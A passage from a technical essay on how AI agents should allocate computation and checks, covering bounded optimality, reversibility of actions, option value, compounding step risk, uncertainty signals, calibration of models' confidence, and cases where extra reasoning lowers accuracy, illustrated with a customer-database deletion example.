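Other simple scores have similar problems. Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that an agent that always runs the most informative computation can gain an arbitrarily small fraction of the available benefit. It may settle a 50-50 question with trivial consequences while ignoring a question whose answer is more certain but where a mistake would be serious. Ranking computations by their value relative to the resources they use can also fail. Suppose an agent has ten minutes and can run either a five-minute test worth $6 or a ten-minute test worth $10. The short test is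 worth more per minute, but running it leaves too little time for the more valuable one.

The *blinkered rule* of Hay and colleagues is a more careful compromise. For each option, the agent considers any number of computations about that option while treating the best alternative as fixed, so it can recognize the value of two more votes on the phone number. The rule splits the problem into a smaller one for each option, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of options. In tests with 25 options, it clearly outperformed every other rule Hay and colleagues tried, including the myopic rule. The myopic agent soon reached positions where no single simulation could change its choice, so it gained little when simulations took less compute.

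The blinkered rule assumes that a computation about one option gives no information about the others. This is often false in planning. If two candidate scripts use the same function to compare names, testing that function gives information about both. The rule then has to be modified, and it can miss the benefit of computations about different options that are useful only together.

### Performance profiles

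Many planning programs are *anytime algorithms*, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to return better ones the longer they run. A *performance profile* describes how the quality of the answer depends on the time spent. An agent that knows the profile can work backwards from the last possible round of thinking to find out when to stop. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the calculation as

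F_d = max{W_d, F_{d+1} − c}

where W_d is the value of acting after d rounds, c is the cost of a round, and F_d is the best the agent can achieve from that point on. At the last round, F_d equals W_d. The agent stops when W_d is at least F_{d+1} − c.

Suppose acting now is worth 0.50, acting after one round is worth 0.52, and acting after two is worth 0.80, before subtracting 0.05 for each round. An agent using the myopic rule stops at once, because the next round adds only 0.02, which is less than 0.05. An agent that works backwards finds that acting after two rounds is worth 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is more than 0.50, so it continues.

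This method depends on an accurate profile. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, observe that real programs rarely improve their answers smoothly. A route planner may make little progress for a while and then find a much shorter path on the other side of an obstacle. A profile averaged over many problems would smooth out that jump and give little help in predicting when it will come. The agent also may not know how good its current plan is, because evaluating a plan can take a lot of computation.

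Budd and colleagues deal with both problems by training a neural network on sample problems. The network receives a few easily measured features of the planner, such as how many trials it has run, and of the problem, such as a racing car's top speed. Its output determines whether the agent keeps planning or acts, and can also adjust the planner's settings. Running the trained network takes very little time, so the agent doesn't spend longer deciding whether to think than it spends thinking. But the network is trained on a particular collection of problems and may work poorly on problems unlike them.

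### Policies learned in advance

Callaway and colleagues also move most of the work into training, but they start from the theory of value of computation. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, uses the fact that the benefit of a computation followed by the best possible continuation lies between two simpler quantities. It is at least the myopic benefit and at most the value of perfect information. The method estimates the value of a computation as

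w₁ × myopic benefit + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant facts − w₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1. Before the agent starts work, an optimisation program tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most.

The best weights depend on the penalty for each computation. Callaway and colleagues fitted similar weights to the exact values in a task where the agent only had to decide when to stop. With a penalty of 0.001 per computation, most of the weight was on perfect information. With a penalty of 0.1, all of it was on the myopic benefit. A low penalty lets the agent run many computations, which may bring it close to the truth, but if the penalty is so high that it can run only one, it gets only the myopic benefit.

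The method was compared with other rules on single choices and on planning routes through a tree of possible moves. Each score is the reward minus a penalty for computation, and the planning scores are per move.

| Rule | Single choice | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Always compute the maximum | 0.20 | −1.74 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered (extended for planning) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
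| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow to compute for large trees |

The learned policy is no better than the blinkered rule for single choices, but it does better in planning, where one computation can affect several options.

Callaway and colleagues also counted the time spent on metareasoning in their tornado example, where an emergency manager has 24 hours of computing time to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Choosing the next simulation took about one to three milliseconds. Even when they allowed a few seconds for this choice, the manager lost at most one simulation. Choosing simulations this way also led to better evacuation decisions than dividing them evenly among the cities. The regress does little harm here because running a simulation takes far longer than choosing one.

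The method requires the agent to have an exact model of what its computations can reveal, and calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a related approach for language models, in which training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely and penalizes its length.

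### Bounded optimality

All these rules approximate the best sequence of computations for the decision at hand. Russell and Subramanian proposed a different goal, *bounded optimality*, in which the designer looks for the program that performs best overall across the situations the agent will face, even if it doesn't find the best computations in each one. The table compares this standard with the three described earlier.

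| Standard | What must be optimal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Every action at every instant | Computing the action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | The answer the program eventually returns | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | The computations and action for each decision | Finding them is often harder than the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | The program as a whole | The designer has to find the program |

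Formally, the best program for a machine M in a set of environments **E** is

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**)

Here L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M, averaged over the environments according to their probabilities. Because V depends on what happens in the world, it already includes any losses from delay. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard can always be met by some program, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must be the best.

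Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. Letters arrive at irregular intervals. When the next one arrives, the machine must sort the current letter by its best reading so far or send it to a reject bin. It can run several neural networks in turn, and the slower ones are more accurate.

Suppose a quick network takes one second and is right 60% of the time, a slow one takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. If a rejected letter is worth nothing, the quick network alone sorts 54% of letters correctly and the slow one alone sorts 45%. Running the quick network and then the slow one sorts 66%, because the machine has an answer after one second and a more reliable one if the next letter takes longer than six seconds to arrive.

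In the paper's simulation, with 40 networks to choose from, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware at around six letters a minute. The sequence also held up better as arrival times became more variable. When the available time is known exactly, or when each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, a single network is the best program of this kind, so a fixed budget is the right rule.

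The best sequence is not ideal for every letter, because it handles typed and scrawled addresses the same way, even though the quick network might be enough for a neatly typed one. Metalevel rationality would require the machine to work out the best sequence for each envelope, which would take time it needs for reading.

Finding the very best program is realistic only for simple machines like this one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets it if there is some constant k such that, for every rival program l′ and all sufficiently complex environments,

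V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

where n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is the worst result at that complexity, and kM is a machine k times faster. In other words, l may need faster hardware to match its rivals, but the extra speed it needs does not keep growing as problems get harder. The standard is useful only if k is modest. A program that needed a machine a million times faster could satisfy the definition and still be worthless.

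With this weaker standard, a designer can build a program for an unknown deadline. The designer takes good programs for deadlines of one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on, and runs them in order. If the deadline turns out to be t seconds, the first program designed for at least t seconds has a limit below 2t, and all the programs up to and including it take less than 4t in total. A machine four times faster can therefore finish them by time t. If each program is the best for its own deadline, the combined program on the faster machine does at least as well as one designed for the true deadline. The combined program still needs a way to stop, either a signal that time is up or a target for the quality of the answer.

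### Whether this only moves the problem to the designer

One objection is that the designer faces a harder problem than the agent did, because searching all possible programs is even less feasible than searching all possible computations. Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

The usual reply is that the designer works out the rule once and the agent benefits from it at every decision. For the 1,000 permanent deletions, the rule of checking only the doubtful rows gained about 40 cents a row over the next-best rule. If the engineer's time to work it out costs $2,000, it pays for itself after about 5,000 similar rows. The designer can also do this work before the agent starts, when delay usually does less harm.

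The designer doesn't need the exact optimum either. Suppose a learning program produces the mail sorter's networks, and each network's accuracy is within ε of the best possible for its running time. Suppose also that the designer's estimates of those accuracies are off by at most ε_q. Russell and Subramanian show that, with high probability, the resulting sequence falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q. If ε is one percentage point and ε_q is two, the loss is at most five points. The guarantee covers only programs that run a fixed sequence of procedures, so another kind of program might do much better.

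The reply works well only for decisions that recur. Russell and Subramanian note that if a designer builds an agent for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality and metalevel rationality are the same. A company that will migrate its database only once cannot spread the effort of designing a special rule over thousands of migrations. It can use a rule developed for similar work, or accept a rough judgement about how long to prepare.

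### When the environment changes

A program is bounded-optimal only for a particular machine and set of environments, but some changes to these do little harm. Callaway and colleagues used weights trained for 20 cities in tests with 10 and 30, and found that the best weights varied little with the number of cities. The program for unknown deadlines also works under different time pressures. When run on a machine four times faster, it beat the sequence designed for each arrival rate that Russell and Subramanian tried. But its design assumes that only the timing changes and the ranking of possible actions stays the same.

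Changes in the problems themselves are more serious. The guarantee for learned networks depends on future letters resembling those in the training data. An agent that keeps learning may alter its own future problems, and Russell and Subramanian point out that little was known about learning under those conditions. They also expect that a small program may have no lasting best configuration, so it would have to adapt to the near future and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

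A sound rule can become a bad one when circumstances change. In the customer database example, the agent is right to delete rows without a $1 check while the company keeps backups. If someone switches the backups off, the check is worth $3 more per row than it costs. An agent still following the old rule would forgo that $3 on every row until someone updated the rule or the agent itself tested whether a backup existed.

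## Estimating how costly and how likely a mistake is

In the customer-records example, a wrong permanent deletion costs $1,000 and happens 0.5% of the time. The designer of a real system has to estimate both figures. The cost depends mostly on facts about the database and the business, which change slowly, but the chance of error can differ from one row to the next.

### Grading the cost

How bad a mistake is depends on how severe the harm is, whether someone can undo it, how many people it affects, how long it goes unnoticed and how much later work builds on it. The number of people affected is easy to overlook, because an agent can reach thousands with one command. If sorting out a wrong email takes $5 of staff time per customer, sending it to 2,000 customers costs $10,000.

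A designer who can't put a dollar figure on every command can grade commands on a scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two scales that run from 0 to 10. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, used them to compare sessions in which users approved each action with sessions in which an automated check did. One scale grades the severity of harm:

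| Grade | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious damage to a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of a company's source code |

The other scale grades how explicitly the user asked for the action. Anthropic had a model apply both scales to sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. This let Anthropic separate harm that users directly requested from harm that the agent caused with less explicit direction.

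The severity grade helps to estimate how much harm a mistake would do, while the explicitness grade is more useful for estimating how likely a mistake is. An agent that deletes 100 database rows is probably doing what the user wants if the user listed those rows, but it may not be if the user only asked it to "tidy up the database". An explicit request does not reduce the harm, though, and a user who asks for a deletion may not know that the backups are off.

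A designer can't use grades directly in an expected-utility calculation, because a 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. The example for grade 7 also covers both a single row and a whole table. The designer can deal with both problems by giving each grade a range of dollar costs and multiplying by the number of records or people affected. The ranges can be wide, because the designer often only needs to know whether the cost is above or below a threshold. For example, a $1 check on permanent deletions pays for itself if a mistaken deletion would cost more than $333.

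### Whether someone can undo the step

An agent can always discard its own notes and reasoning (*Revisable by Design*, 2026), but it can undo only some of its changes to the outside world. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what recovery would take. The examples here apply those classes to the customer database.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
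|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading the schema |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Editing a private script after saving a copy |
| R2 | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leaves things acceptably close to how they were | Deleting a row that the agent can copy back for $20 |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of effort | Changing who can log in to the database |
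| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Emailing a customer |

An agent can restore the exact earlier state only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of every change may meet only the first condition. Once a customer has read an email, the third condition fails, even if the company keeps copies.

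Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call. They judged that 333 change nothing (R0) and that 115 of the other 203 make changes that can't be reversed (R4). These are draft judgements, and people disagree about which actions are risky, but the results suggest that a designer shouldn't assume most changes are reversible.

The same action can also be easy to undo in one setting and impossible to undo in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs with unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost text from a rich-text editor. A rule that graded how reversible "close tab" is by its name alone would be wrong in some of these cases.

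A mistake is often harder to repair the longer it goes unnoticed, because other people build on it. In another test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and someone else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A method that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file could remove only the agent's edit, but it had to leave the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In a database test, undoing the creation of a table returned the database to its original state but deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show how an undo can fail but not how often it does.

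The $20 repair cost in the records example therefore assumes that someone finds the mistake early. If a customer whose record is missing places an order and the system creates a new account, someone has to restore the record and merge the two accounts.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers from 1974 explained why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution even from someone who doesn't mind risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

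Suppose a road is worth $10 million. The forest in its path will turn out to be worth either nothing or $16 million, with equal probability, and the city will find out which in a year. The forest is worth $8 million on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the road now. If the city waits, it can build the road if the forest proves worthless and keep the forest otherwise. Waiting is worth $13 million on average, so it beats building now as long as a year's delay costs less than $3 million. Henry proved more generally that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads to irreversible decisions too often.

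The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the city wouldn't learn more about the forest over the next year, it would gain nothing by waiting.

Later work qualified the result. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision, but that some conclusions change when the choice is how much to develop rather than whether to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade present benefits for future ones. Neither complication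 applies to the records example, because the agent either deletes a row or doesn't, and the sums are small.

### Lowering the stakes instead of checking

An agent can sometimes get the benefit of waiting without delaying the work. Suppose the company moves deleted rows to a holding table for 30 days before erasing them, at a cost of $0.50 a row. Customers and staff see the cleaned-up database immediately, but until the rows are erased, someone can restore a wrongly deleted one for $20. If someone notices every mistake in that time, deleting a row is worth 0.995 × $10 − 0.005 × $20 − $0.50 = $9.35.

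| Method | Average value per row |
|---|---|
| Delete permanently without a check | $4.95 |
| Delete permanently if the row passes a $1 check | $7.95 |
| Delete without a check and hold the row for 30 days | $9.35 |

Holding every row earns $9,350 per 1,000 rows, which is also more than the $8,492 from checking only the doubtful rows, the best of the earlier rules. Once the company has the holding table, it should drop the check, because checking is worth nothing when a deletion is recoverable.

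The holding table adds $4.90 a row, not counting its 50-cent cost. This is consistent with Hanemann's limit because it is less than the $5.00 that perfect information would be worth. The 10-cent difference is the average cost of restoring rows.

These figures depend on people noticing mistakes in time. If people notice a share d of wrong deletions within 30 days, the average value per row is $4.45 + $4.90 × d. Holding rows is better than the $1 check if d is above about 71%, and better than doing neither if d is above about 10%. A son whose record has disappeared may not find out until he next places an order, possibly in a year. The company could hold rows for longer, or email both customers when it merges their records.

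### How small risks add up

An agent that takes many steps can fail often even if each step is quite safe. If step i has a probability pᵢ of going wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An agent that takes twenty steps, each with a 1% risk of a mistake, has about an 18% chance of making at least one. To keep the risk for the whole task at 1%, it would need to reduce the risk at each step to about 0.05%.

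Errors can also share a cause. Suppose the only possible mistake is a misreading of the schema, which has a 1% chance of happening and would spoil all twenty steps. The task then fails 1% of the time, with twenty errors each time. The expected number of errors is 0.2, the same as when errors are independent. Independent errors are worse if any single error ruins the task, but shared errors are worse if the company can absorb one mistake and not twenty.

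Long chains of steps may also fail more often than you would expect from the failure rate of each step. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested agents built on six leading models with questions about a folder of relevant and irrelevant financial documents. The models were right 92% to 100% of the time on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but 38% to 71% of the time on questions that needed five. If every look-up had the same chance of failing, a model that scored 92% with two would score about 80% with five. The exact figures are uncertain because each model answered only seven five-look-up questions, three times each.

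The stakes of an early step should include the damage it can do later. Testing the deletion script on a copy of the database harms nothing, but an error that the test misses can do serious damage when the script runs on the real database. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test misses a fault that would wrongly delete 50 rows. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 × $1,000 = $2,500 if the deletions are permanent, but only $50 if the holding table lets someone restore each row for $20.

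### Signals that a step may be wrong

The past error rate for a type of step gives a starting estimate of how likely a mistake is. A designer can use several signals from the model itself or another model to tell which particular steps are likely to be wrong.

| Signal | Formula | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated proposals | H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) | Several samples |
| Top-two margin | Δ = p(a₁) − p(a₂) | Several samples |
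| Sequence probability | p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(y_L) | Token probabilities |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ)) | Token probabilities |
| Mean token entropy | (1/L) Σ Hᵢ | Probabilities of the alternative tokens |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives | One extra question |
| Judge's score | q = max_k p_k | A second model |

The agent proposes the next action several times, and p(a) is the share of proposals for action a. Entropy H measures how widely the proposals are spread, and the margin Δ is p(a₁) − p(a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the most common and second most common actions. If six of ten proposals are to delete a row, three are to leave it and one is to ask a person, the entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.90 and the margin is 0.3. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0 and the margin is 1.

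Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, calculated both measures for agents carrying out tasks on websites. Failed runs had higher entropy and smaller margins than successful ones, and the gap widened at later steps. Designers can use these measures to decide where to add computation. The method works with any model that can answer more than once, but equivalent proposals have to be grouped first so that "N/A" and "Not found", for example, don't count as a disagreement.

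**Token probabilities.** A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In the table, p(yᵢ) is the probability of token i given everything before it, L is the number of tokens, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the token at position i. These signals can be computed from a single answer, but some companies that sell access to a model don't reveal its token probabilities.

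In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested these signals on 2,411 steps by an agent doing simulated household tasks. Another model labelled each step right or wrong. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right step above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored about 0.70 when calculated on the text of the action, but 0.60 to 0.68 on the reasoning that led up to it.

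The direction of the signal can also change when a model reasons before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that one model's high-probability answers were more likely to be right than low-probability ones when it answered directly, but less likely to be right when it reasoned first. A designer should therefore test the signal in the mode the agent will use.

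**Stated confidence.** Any model can estimate how likely its work is to be right, but the estimate may be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that finished code written by the same model would work. On 100 difficult programming tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average estimate of 73% and succeeded on 35%. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 77% and succeeded on 22%.

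Telling the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate made them less overconfident. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the estimates fell by about the same amount for working and faulty code, so looking for bugs didn't help to tell the two apart. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied four older models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* and found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did.

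A separate model can judge the proposed step by assigning a probability to each possible verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Its score q is the probability of the verdict it favours. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a fast judge called JEV, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. When choosing the better of two answers, JEV was right 85.4% of the time if both were written in the same style, but 76.6% of the time if the worse answer was written more elaborately. A judge can also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying model.

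### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Agreement among repeated proposals is good evidence that a proposal is correct only if the model's mistakes vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a father and son share a name and address. An agent that looks for duplicate records by comparing only names and addresses may propose deleting the son's record ten times out of ten. The entropy of its proposals is then 0 and the margin is 1, the same as if it had proposed a correct deletion all ten times.

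Suppose 4.1% of deletions in the doubtful group are wrong, half of these mistakes appear in every sample, and the samples always agree on correct deletions. A unanimous vote then lowers the chance of error to about 2.1%, still above the 1% limit for a permanent deletion. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would not help, because the remaining mistakes appear in every sample.

Several experiments in 2026 found mistakes that models repeated when sampled again. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave nine wrong answers and repeated the original error in all three further samples for four of them. Claude Sonnet did the same for two of its eight wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed on 88% of a set of hard science questions, but its most common answer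 was right on only 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with itself less often and was right slightly more often.

Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the probability that two of the wrong answers chosen at random are the same is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if four of six wrong answers are the same and the other two differ from them and from each other, C is 12/30 = 0.4. Althoubi ran two models with their reasoning mode on and off, without changing anything else. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. On four-option science questions, C rose from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model. The models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so reasoning helped overall, but checking whether answers agreed became a less reliable way to spot the mistakes that remained.

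Token probabilities can catch some errors that voting misses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that small open models gave with at least 95% confidence. More than 68% of the errors persisted across ten further samples, and agreement separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 in one model and 0.52 in another. A measure of token entropy reached 0.69 and 0.73. Voting works better in other settings. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that disagreement among samples predicted failures much better than token uncertainty from a single answer did. Designers therefore have reason to use both signals when they can get them.

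### When a stated probability can be trusted

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the many steps where it says 90%, about 90% are right. Good ranking requires only that right steps tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, so an agent can rank its steps well and still give probabilities that are far too high.

Calibration matters most when an agent claims to be nearly certain. If it claims to be 99% sure but is right 97% of the time, the chance of error is 3% instead of 1%, which triples the expected loss. For a permanent deletion that would lose $1,000 if mistaken, the expected loss rises from $10 to $30. If the agent claims to be 50% sure but is right 48% of the time, the same gap of two percentage points raises the expected loss by only 4%.

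Two common measures give an overall picture. For N predictions, where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if not, the Brier score is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error divides the predictions into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

Σ_b (N_b/N) × |average confidence in band b − accuracy in band b|

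where N_b is the number of predictions in the band. Lower is better on both measures. Both can hide the errors that matter most, because expected calibration error gives the same weight to a two-point gap at 50% as at 99%. A designer who will let an agent delete rows permanently only when it is at least 99% sure should look at the accuracy of those claims in particular.

Checking a claim that an agent's error rate is low takes a lot of data. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, you would need to see about 300 steps in a row without a failure, because an agent with a 1% error rate still has about a 5% chance of getting that many right.

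### Confident errors in 2026

Recent models differ widely in calibration, and the same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly on another. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Sánchez asked models to read charts, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked them to name the author of a piece of writing.

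| Source | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Sánchez | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| *Frontier models need only one text* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| *Frontier models need only one text* | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

On the chart questions, two models stated almost the same confidence, but one made more than five times as many mistakes. In the authorship test, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, compared with about 3% for two Gemini 4 models and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

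Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful for ranking. In the geometry study, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17, but shouldn't expect to solve three-quarters of them.

Models also use the confidence scale differently, so a threshold set for one model can't be reused for another. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about changes in satellite images. Gemini 3 Flash stated at least 90% confidence in 89.1% of its answers and was right in 84.9% of those. GPT-6 Astra did so in 45.4% of its answers and was right in 98.9% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.9% and was right every time, though that is probably too few answers to establish an error rate below 1%. A rule that skipped checks at 90% confidence or above would miss most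 of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes and send nearly all of Opus 5.5's answers for checking.

Judges make confident errors too. Li and colleagues gave JEV and GPT-6 Astra pairs of answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. When the judges gave their verdicts a probability of at least 90%, JEV was wrong 6.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 2.0%. On easier pairs, the error rates were 2.1% for JEV and 3.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

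A designer can correct for miscalibration by recording how often the agent is right at each level of stated confidence and using those frequencies instead. Another method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The correction may not carry over to new work. Li and colleagues fitted a separate constant to a small sample from each of three sets of judgements. On new items from the same sets, JEV's probabilities improved in one set and got worse in the other two.

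The holding table also makes calibration less important. If an agent claims a 1% chance of error and the true chance is 3%, a permanent deletion is a clear mistake, with an expected utility of minus $20.30. A recoverable deletion is still worth making, because the chance of error only has to be below about 33%.

### Whether to think longer or find a missing fact

When an agent is likely to make a mistake, the right response depends on whether it already has the information it needs. If it has a script and must decide whether the script handles empty fields correctly, thinking longer can help. If it lacks a fact it needs, such as whether two people live at the same address, it has to get that fact from somewhere else.

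In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV was right 68.4% of the time on logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the answer, while GPT-6 Astra, which can reason first, was right 95.9% of the time. When the question was whether supplied evidence supported an answer, JEV scored 87.3% and GPT-6 Astra 88.4%. On longer answers with no reference text to check them against, JEV and two GPT models agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, although their average confidence was above 90%. The tasks and models differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning or of evidence.

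Kaddour and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to add a setting to a web browser. Before any code was written, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the main risk was not knowing the exact name for the setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. After another agent wrote plausible-looking code, a reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. The name could have been confirmed from Chromium's documentation, but not by rereading the project's files.

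None of the signals in the table can reliably reveal a missing fact. The models that produce them may all have the same incomplete information, so all the signals can indicate high confidence when that information is misleading. The designer can have the agent list the facts its choice depends on and where it found each one. The designer can also use past cases with known answers to compare how much accuracy improves when the agent reasons for longer with how much it improves when the agent receives the missing fact.

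An agent may be able to find the missing fact without asking a person. In Sánchez's tests, the answers were always in the folder, but mixing in irrelevant documents lowered the models' accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points. An agent in that situation should search further before it interrupts anyone.

When a permanent deletion is doubtful, the agent leaves the row alone by default, which is worth $0. If a phone call to the household would settle whether the records belong to one person, the call is worth up to 0.959 × $10 = $9.59 before subtracting its cost. If nobody answers, the agent can still delete the row and keep it in the holding table, which is worth $8.27 on average if any mistake is found within 30 days.

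## Dividing reasoning and automated checks among the steps of a task

After a designer has estimated how likely each step is to go wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, the agent needs a rule for deciding which steps get extra effort. It can reason for longer, compare several proposals, make a new plan, pass the step to a larger model or run an automated check. Most of these take more *test-time compute*, the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting. More test-time compute often improves results but can also make them worse, so an agent shouldn't give every step as much as possible, even when computing is cheap.

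### When more computation makes results worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents questions that models answer less accurately after reasoning for longer. In one, the model has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has, but the prompt also contains up to five irrelevant mathematical statements. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. The researchers also ranked five DeepSeek R1 answers to each question by length. With five irrelevant statements, accuracy was 70% among the shortest answers and 30% among the longest.

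The result for Opus 4 is better evidence than the one for DeepSeek R1 that long reasoning causes errors, because Opus 4's accuracy fell when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning. R1's accuracy did not fall when they set its reasoning budget, so it may have given long answers because it was already following a wrong approach. Gema and colleagues also designed these questions to produce the effect. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. But agents often have irrelevant material in their prompts, such as the results of earlier searches, so the problem could arise in ordinary use.

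A model can also find the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off models' reasoning at many points and made them answer immediately. On a test of mathematics with pictures, the model VL-Rethinker scored 70.5% with no reasoning and 73.0% with its full reasoning. If it had always stopped at the first point where its answer was right, it would have scored 84.9%.

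No agent could follow that stopping rule, because it requires knowing the right answer. The rule also counts lucky guesses as right answers. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten stopping points would be right at least once 94% of the time. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because models lost a right answer on 24% of questions with free-form answers and only 11% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Existing early-stopping methods removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not reduce the number of right answers lost.

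Extra samples can also lower an agent's success rate. Lee and colleagues had a web agent propose several actions at each step and take the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one proposal to 43.2% with ten, then stopped improving. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 20.2% with five, 17.9% with ten and 15.1% with twenty, while average token use per task rose from 169,000 to 3.6 million. They ran each setting only once there, but the steady decline makes chance a less likely explanation.

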